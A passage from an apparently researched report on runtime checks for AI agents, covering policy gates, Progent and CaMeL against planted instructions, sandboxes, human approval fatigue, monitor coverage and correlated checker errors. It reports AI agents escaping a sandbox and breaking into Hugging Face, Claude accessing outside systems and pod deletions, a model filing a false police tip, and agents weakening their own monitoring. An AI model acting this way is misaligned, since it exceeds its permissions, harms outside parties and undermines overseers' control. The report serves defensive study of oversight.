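Rule 6 matters because developers keep adding tools. If the gate allowed unlisted tools by default, every new one would be unrestricted until somebody wrote a rule for it.

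### What a gate can enforce in principle

The theory of such gates is much older than AI agents. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that watch a program run step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on rejects any attempt to send. Rule 2 in the email policy works the same way.

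A monitor like this can enforce a policy only if it can judge each run without knowing about other possible runs. Any violation must also show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later may make up for it.

"The agent must eventually close every ticket it opens" fails this test. An open ticket might still be closed later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a deadline makes the policy a safety property, because the monitor can then detect a missed deadline. But stopping the agent at that point won't close the ticket, and Schneider notes that monitors can't enforce every safety property.

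Policies about information fail for a different reason. An email reveals something about salaries if different salaries would have changed its text. A single run can't show whether that is true, because it contains only one set of salaries. A gate therefore has to enforce a stricter policy that guarantees the intended one. Rule 2 does this by banning all email once the agent has opened a payroll file, so it also blocks harmless email.

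In a later paper, *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described monitors that can suppress an action or insert one of their own, as well as stop the program. Their follow-up paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some policies that require something good to happen. For example, if a shop requires every payment to have a matching order, the monitor can hold back a payment until the agent places the order, and then release both.

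This approach is limited because an agent often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. If the order form asks for a payment reference, the agent can't fill it in while the monitor is holding the payment. A trial run in a copy of the agent's environment, as in Caper, partly avoids the problem because the command actually runs there.

Ligatti and colleagues require a good monitor to be sound, meaning that what it lets through always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the effect of acceptable runs. In this report's terms, soundness is a miss rate of zero and transparency is a false-alarm rate of zero. Both are relative to the written policy, so the email gate is sound even when it sends the draft budget to all staff, which the policy allows.

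### Writing a policy for each task

A fixed policy has to suit every task, so it is usually too loose for some and too strict for others. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more, but ordinary software still enforces the policy. For each action, Progent checks the rules that forbid the tool, then those that allow it, and refuses anything that no rule covers.

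In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that is waiting in an email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to Slack. The model proposes a wider policy that includes the tools for this, and the wider policy needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that account.
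4. One of the recent emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent refuses.

The planted instructions might also fool the model that revises the policy. Progent therefore checks every revision with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of actions that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

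A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver looks for an action that P′ allows and P doesn't. If there is none, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise, the change is an expansion and needs approval. So between approvals the set of allowed actions can shrink but never grow, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

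In those tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. That setting removes the guarantee, so the results mostly measure how well GPT-4o writes policies. It writes them well, since attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the first policy was never changed. When people reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the revisions were expansions, so reviewing them might not take much time.

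The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the first policy was right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's security depends on correct and complete policies, and Shi and colleagues accept that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that is too broad. Given the request "clean up old branches", a model might reasonably write a policy that lets the agent delete remote branches. Progent would then enforce that policy even if the user wanted only local branches deleted.

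### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, defends against planted instructions by fixing the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

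Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a group chat. The plan has three steps:

1. Read the messages in the chat.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

Someone who plants instructions in the chat can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model never reads the chat. The plan alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, a guarantee called control-flow integrity. But the planted text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the agent would send the message there.

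To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A policy checks the labels before each action. It could block a message to an address that came from the chat, or stop a private file from being sent to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. *SPA* (2026) traces these checks to two older ideas in computer security: integrity, which keeps untrustworthy data from influencing important actions, and confidentiality, which keeps sensitive data from people who shouldn't have it.

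Researchers often run CaMeL without policies, which makes the two layers easy to confuse in test results. *MetaPI* (2026), for instance, uses CaMeL's default setting, which allows every action, so all the protection comes from making the plan first.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, one of the gaps that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, that text can influence the plan. CaMeL also offers little protection against ordinary failures. If the privileged model takes "clean up old branches" to include remote branches, its original plan will include deleting them.

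### The tasks that strict designs lose

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo and completes a comparable share of tasks. Newer tests suggest this result depends on leaving the policies off and choosing tasks an agent can plan in advance.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without policies, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 18 with each model. The policies stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but only 5 of 622 attacks had succeeded without them. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan. On this benchmark, the policies reduced the number of completed runs by nearly half and prevented very few attacks. They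 could be more useful against an attacker who targets actions that the plan does contain.

Planning in advance has its own cost. An agent can plan "pay this bill" before it opens the bill, but it can't always know beforehand that a shop will require a login code sent by email. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks that all need it, and measured how many an agent completed with no attack under way:

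| Protection | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 11.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but the agent completed no tasks, which made it easy to protect. Progent did badly because these tasks involve more tools. Its model misjudged which ones the agent would need, and the errors accumulated until the policy blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT, which also starts with a plan and a list of permissions but can revise them, preserved the most of the agent's ability to complete tasks. Some of the same researchers designed DRIFT, and the models are old, so the ranking is less informative than the size of the losses.

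#### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues try to recover the lost tasks by letting the model declare in its plan that the agent will treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. The plan needs this declaration if, for example, the user asks the agent to follow payment instructions in a file. The model writes the declaration before reading the file, and reviewers can find it because it is explicit. Their agent, Randori, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both failures were on a task in which the user had told the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, and labels can't show whether those instructions are genuine.

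Randori also has a computer-checked proof that, roughly, changing a secret can't change what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. There is a matching result for untrusted data. Schneider's monitors can't enforce this kind of policy exactly, because it depends on comparing different runs. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found that its tracking can miss some leaks.

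Another approach is to write much larger plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner can't know in advance what will appear. The plans contain about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan is fallbacks that never run. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the same agent's result was 28%. Attackers could still influence which of the planned branches the agent took.

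Software can examine the whole of a plan written in advance before anything happens, which no step-by-step gate can do. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path it could take and checks each path against the policy. For example, it can enforce "close every ticket you open" by rejecting any plan with a path that leaves a ticket open. It returns that path to the model, which can repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

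Schneider's monitors can be combined without losing their guarantees, because an action that has to pass two monitors obeys both policies. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that a group of CaMeL agents can lack control-flow integrity even when each agent has it alone, and proposes a version designed for groups. *SPA* extends planning and labels to agents that carry information from one request to the next.

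### Sandboxes and commands that rules can't read

These research designs assume tools with clear names and arguments, such as "send email". But a coding agent does much of its work through the shell, a single tool that can run almost anything. A rule that matches the beginning of a command can detect "python", but not what the Python program will do.

A sandbox doesn't need to know. It limits the effects of a command, so if a program tries to write to a forbidden folder, the operating system refuses, however the program is written. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company combines a sandbox with rules for its own staff:

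- **Files.** Codex can write only in approved folders, and administrators have removed the option of running it without a sandbox.
- **Network.** Codex can reach a list of expected sites and can't reach certain others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. It needs approval for unfamiliar ones.
- **Commands.** Some common, harmless commands can run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that only display a proposed code change. Rules can block specific dangerous commands or send them for approval.

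Unfamiliar sites require approval because nobody can list every place where an agent might leak a file. But an agent can also leak a file through an approved site. When Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Programmers use such sites every day, so a company may well have approved the address. Auto mode's monitor stopped the upload because it compared what Claude was about to publish, and where, with what the user had asked for.

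Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic calls them safe but says that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the actions that need to leave Codex's sandbox are mundane, such as simple network requests. A person who has to approve each one has a strong reason to loosen the rules.

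### How users loosen the rules

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. If they are shares of those with a rule, about half of that group had, or roughly 24% of active users.

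A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI, where a settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

Claude Code applies allow rules before it consults the monitor, so broad allow rules would let the commands most capable of causing harm bypass the monitor. Auto mode therefore suspends these rules. It also suspends rules that allow any script run through a package manager (a tool that installs software and can also run a project's own scripts). Anthropic calls the suspension a best effort and says that any list of such rules "will inevitably be incomplete".

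Auto mode suspends the broad rules in the user's settings but doesn't delete them, so they apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches to Manual mode to supervise a delicate job may get less protection than before. If an old rule allows all Python commands, for example, those commands run without a prompt or a monitor.

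## Human approval, missing coverage and other everyday breakdowns

In Manual mode, Claude Code relies on the user to judge most commands. A person who approves prompts has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, just as a monitor model does.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which it thinks suggests that many people click without reading. They may, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of this because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.99%. Real users refuse 3%, so most of their refusals probably have other causes, such as a command that takes the wrong approach. Testing whether users notice danger requires showing them dangerous commands.

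### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic did this in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

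| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. There were enough trials that the 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at roughly 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for auto mode.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same however long the session was. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless prompts stop reading them. But some of the decline may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how the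 study chose when to show the dangerous command.

Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Sending people fewer prompts would help, but on these figures they would still approve most dangerous commands.

Approval prompts that come late in a session can be the important ones. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In Manual mode, they would have gone for approval to someone who had perhaps already approved dozens of harmless commands.

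#### What the testers didn't have at stake

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted database wouldn't have affected them. An engineer whose own work is at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The choice of commands matters more, because a reviewer can reject a clearly dangerous command without knowing what the user wanted. The study therefore mostly measured whether reviewers were paying attention. It didn't test vague requests like "clean up old branches", where people have their main advantage and auto mode does worst.

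It also gives no false-alarm rate for either side. A full comparison would count the harmless commands that each side refused during the study, because a checker that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since its false-alarm rate in March was 0.4%.

Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. That is a good reason to repeat the test independently, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Auto mode is very probably the better checker for obviously dangerous commands. The 13.6% figure is much less reliable as an estimate of how an engineer would do with their own production database.

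### Requiring both approvals

A cautious developer might want a command to run only if both auto mode and a person approve it. In the study, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Requiring both approvals would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%, and someone would have had to answer every prompt.

If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, or about 16. They caught 6, and chance alone would rarely produce so low a number. Their errors were correlated with auto mode's, perhaps because some of the commands looked less alarming than others. But even with independent errors, the testers would still have missed about 100 of the 116. They added little mainly because they caught so few dangerous commands of any kind.

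Adding auto mode to human approval makes a far bigger difference. Auto mode would have stopped 800 of the 910 commands that the testers missed on their own.

Asking a person can still be useful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single permission requests. These rates don't directly measure attention, because plans give people more to disagree with. But users see plans less often, and plans describe things they understand. A list headed "I will delete these 14 branches from the shared server" is easier to judge than a deletion command with a pattern in it.

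The study also didn't test people in the role that newer systems give them, which is to step in after a monitor has found something wrong. Auto mode, for example, prompts the user when the monitor's refusals reach a limit. Such prompts are rare and give the user a reason to be suspicious, so people may do much better on them than on one dangerous command hidden among dozens of safe ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

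### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

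Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower share at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, though, and auto mode could still have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones, then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would include serious harm. The order reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4). Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, or the number of sessions readers would need to calculate a confidence interval.

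The people in the two groups probably differed as well. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users had chosen it. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to supervise production changes personally would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, and mistakes in that work were more likely to reach severity 7. That would make manual approval look worse than auto mode even if it worked just as well.

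Using a model as the grader adds two further problems. In a manual session, the user may have read the prompt for an unrequested action and approved it because it seemed like a good idea, but the grader could still count it as harm the user hadn't asked for. And if the grader was a Claude model, like auto mode's monitor, it may have missed the same harmful actions as the monitor, which would make auto mode look safer than it was.

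Sessions in auto mode tend to run longer without interruption, so each has more opportunities for harm, which may instead bias the comparison against auto mode. The comparison is consistent with the tester study and gives some reason to think manual approval fails in real projects too, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevented.

### The monitor that wasn't running

The break-in at Hugging Face came from sessions without OpenAI's usual monitors. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards its customers get and relied on a sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems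 in search of answers to their tasks and ran code on 41 production workers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe several earlier chances to intervene:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board that agents have improvised in Artifactory, and sees forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run |
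| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI leads to a full investigation |
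| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI's investigation began eight days after the break-in started and three days after the victim had announced it.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors already covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says the system it had deployed by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

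That is plausible, because the agents often wrote plainly about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", and weighed that against its goal. But OpenAI had improved its monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitor should do well on this case. The result is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on a new kind of incident.

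#### An alert that changed nothing

An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The staff on call investigated, found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. Suspicious network activity may have looked normal in a hacking test. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

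The earlier formula for what a checker stops therefore needs a third term when the checker only raises alerts:

share of dangerous activity stopped = coverage × recall × share of alerts that lead to action in time

A company with 95% coverage and 90% recall that responds in time to half of its alerts would stop about 43% of the dangerous activity. On 27 June, the security tool recorded the activity and classified it as suspicious, but no response came in time.

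OpenAI has since changed both its monitoring and its response to alerts. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and by October it had added the layered system of probes and reviewers. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

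#### Why 99% coverage may not be enough

The missing safeguards also seem to have made the agents more dangerous. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often an agent on ExploitGym tried to compromise systems outside its task. The rate could be over 100 times lower with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in production than with the simpler research setup. The agents were therefore most likely to do harm in the sessions that had no monitor.

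Suppose a company monitors 99% of its agents' activity, and dangerous actions are 100 times as common in the other 1%. The unmonitored 1% would contain about half of all dangerous actions. A company that reports only its coverage of total traffic could miss this. It also needs to ask why some sessions lack a monitor, and whether the same reason makes those sessions riskier.

### Incidents that took months to find

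Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluations. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the evaluations. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

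The review also had a coverage gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The automated search that selected them missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

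Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is a useful test of the scan, but there were only four, and the scan could still miss incidents that leave different traces.

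#### The false police tip

A less severe case came to light soon afterwards. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the automated task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned a real unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report, adds that the website contained no description of the killer.

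The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

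Nobody was trying to defeat a check here. According to Bot Mutiny, the model's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, personal data and destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. A fixed rule against submitting forms to outside sites would have stopped the tip, but also many harmless tasks, since some websites treat even a search box as a form.

A monitor model could have been more selective without knowing anything about the murder. The task and the message were enough to show that the tip was false, since a language model can't have seen anyone in the street. The evidence was in the logs the whole time, but logs provide coverage only when a person or a program reads them. A session reviewer that reported within 30 minutes, as OpenAI's did in March, could have allowed Anthropic to warn the police by the next morning.

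Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It also describes cases in which Claude exploited basic software flaws or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. US officials responded that AI companies must notify anyone affected by security incidents involving their models, but a company can do that only once it has noticed the incident.

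Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That makes sense in the meantime, because an agent without internet access can't file a tip even if the monitoring fails.

Agents can also weaken the monitoring themselves. OpenAI published six incident reports alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September, and SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* page mentions two internal incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring.

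### What false alarms cost

Each false alarm takes someone's time or stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong, and people react by finding ways to avoid the alarms. Running every check on every session and blocking anything doubtful is therefore not the answer.

Manual approval is the extreme case, because it interrupts the user for nearly every action that could matter. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox. Answering them all would take a person two hours at ten seconds each, or twelve hours at a minute each. The agent also has to wait for each answer. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight in auto mode so that finished work is ready by morning. An agent that needed manual approval at 2 a.m. would stop until someone woke up.

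Alerts that go to a response team also take up staff time. If only 2% of alerts are real, as in the earlier example of a million actions, and each takes 20 minutes to check, the team spends about 17 hours for every real problem it finds. With so many false alerts, OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be very disruptive, because staff would keep pausing experiments over alerts they couldn't clear in time. The rule is practical only because it covers the most severe alerts, and only if most of those are real.

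Users often turn off checks when they can. Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, the software company mentioned earlier, towards bypassing the checks entirely, and that Gusto adopted auto mode to stop this. Anthropic tells this story to promote auto mode, but it is consistent with the company's usage figures, in which a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with nearly all permission checks off.

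A stricter checker can therefore stop fewer dangerous actions overall. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage of auto mode's monitor alone caught 93.4% of overeager actions, compared with 83% for both stages together, but it raised about 20 times as many false alarms. If those false alarms led more than about 11% of users to turn it off, it would stop fewer dangerous actions than the two-stage version would if nobody turned that off (0.89 × 93.4% is about 83%). This assumes that the users who turn it off have agents no more dangerous than anyone else's. If those users do the riskiest work, a smaller share of them turning it off would cancel the benefit.

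## When a checker with the agent's weights adds assurance

The testers in Anthropic's study added little to auto mode, partly because they tended to miss the same commands it did. Shared misses are a bigger worry when the checker runs on the agent's own model. If the agent interprets "clean up old branches" as including branches on a shared server, a second copy of the model may interpret the request the same way and approve the deletion.

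But the copy could also catch the mistake. The model may be able to tell local branches from remote ones, and the agent may have forgotten the difference partway through a long job. A copy that sees only the request and the command would then have a fair chance of noticing. The value of a same-weights checker depends on how often it fails in the same situations as the agent.

### How much harm gets past both

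Let x stand for a situation the agent can face, including the task, the user's words and the files it has read. Let a(x) be the chance that the agent attempts harm in that situation, and m(x) the chance that the checker misses the attempt. If x includes everything that affects them both, the two chances multiply within each situation. Averaging over all situations then gives

unblocked harm = E[a·m] = E[a] × E[m] + Cov(a, m)

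E is the average over the situations the agent meets in use. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, E[(a − E[a]) × (m − E[m])], which multiplies out to E[a·m] − E[a] × E[m]. The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss harm more often in situations where the agent is more likely to attempt it, and negative if it tends to miss harm less often there.

Suppose 95% of an agent's sessions are easy and 5% are hard, perhaps because the user's request is vague:

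| Sessions | Share of all sessions | Agent attempts harm | Checker misses it | Unblocked harm, as a share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard | 5% | 20% | 60% | 0.60% |
| All | 100% | 1.95% | 7.75% | 0.65% |

A developer who knew only the two averages and assumed independence would expect harm in 1.95% × 7.75%, or 0.15%, of sessions. The true rate is about four times as high, and the hard sessions account for 93% of the harm.

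The checker misses 33% (0.65 ÷ 1.95) of the harm this agent attempts, although its average miss rate across sessions is below 8%. A developer who planted harmful actions in a random sample of sessions would measure the average, and would have to test the checker on the agent's own attempts to discover the 33% miss rate.

A checker that misses more attempts on average can therefore be the better choice. One that missed 15% of attempts in every kind of session would have nearly twice the average miss rate, but it would let harm through in only 0.29% of sessions.

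### Programs that failed together

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models. They sometimes had several teams write the same program separately, then used the output that most of the programs agreed on. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs.

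In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million random test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but on more than a thousand of the tests at least two versions failed, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent.

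Eckhardt and Lee had explained how this can happen even if the teams never speak to each other, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others. If θ(x) is the chance that a newly written version fails on input x, then two versions written separately fail together with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance can't be negative, so these versions never do better than independence on average, and they do worse whenever the difficulty varies.

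Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered two programs developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance becomes a covariance, as in the formula for agents and checkers, and it can be negative, so two programs with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than independent ones would. An agent and a same-weights checker aren't quite Eckhardt and Lee's case because they do different jobs, but sharing a model brings them closer to it.

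The most useful result for someone designing runtime checks comes from Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They pair a complex system with one simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails on a particular case and the simple one has a fault. Whether the simple system has a fault is settled before any case arrives, so a failure of the complex system on one case says nothing about it, and the two probabilities multiply:

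chance that both fail ≤ (chance that the complex system fails) × (chance that the simple system has a fault)

Suppose a monitor model misses 17% of dangerous deletions on a server, and there is a 2% chance that a rule meant to block all such deletions has a gap. The chance that a dangerous deletion gets past both is then at most 0.34%. The developer can calculate this bound without knowing which deletions are hard for the monitor. However, as Littlewood and Rushby discuss at length, both numbers are uncertain, and a single misunderstanding of what needs protecting could lead the developer to underestimate both.

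A rule-based gate can serve as the simple part, but a second language model can't, because nobody could argue that it might be free of faults. If the chance that it has a fault is 100%, the bound is no better than the complex system's failure rate.

### How alike language models' errors are

The evidence suggests that buying a checker from another company adds less independence than a developer would hope.

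*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

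Sharing a developer raised this agreement by roughly 2 to 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8 on the leaderboard that recorded architectures. But pairs of accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs, so using a checker from another vendor doesn't guarantee that its errors will differ from the agent's. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

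Suppose the checker solves each problem itself and objects when its answer differs from the agent's. It misses an error only when it gives the same wrong answer. If the checker also fails on half of the problems the agent gets wrong, and its answer matches the agent's in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the agent's errors. If the answers matched in only 33% of those cases, it would miss about 17%.

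#### Ten judges worth three and a half

Adding more checkers brings diminishing returns if their errors are correlated. The average of n independent votes has 1/n of the variance of a single vote. If each pair of voters has an error correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger than that, so the panel is worth only

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

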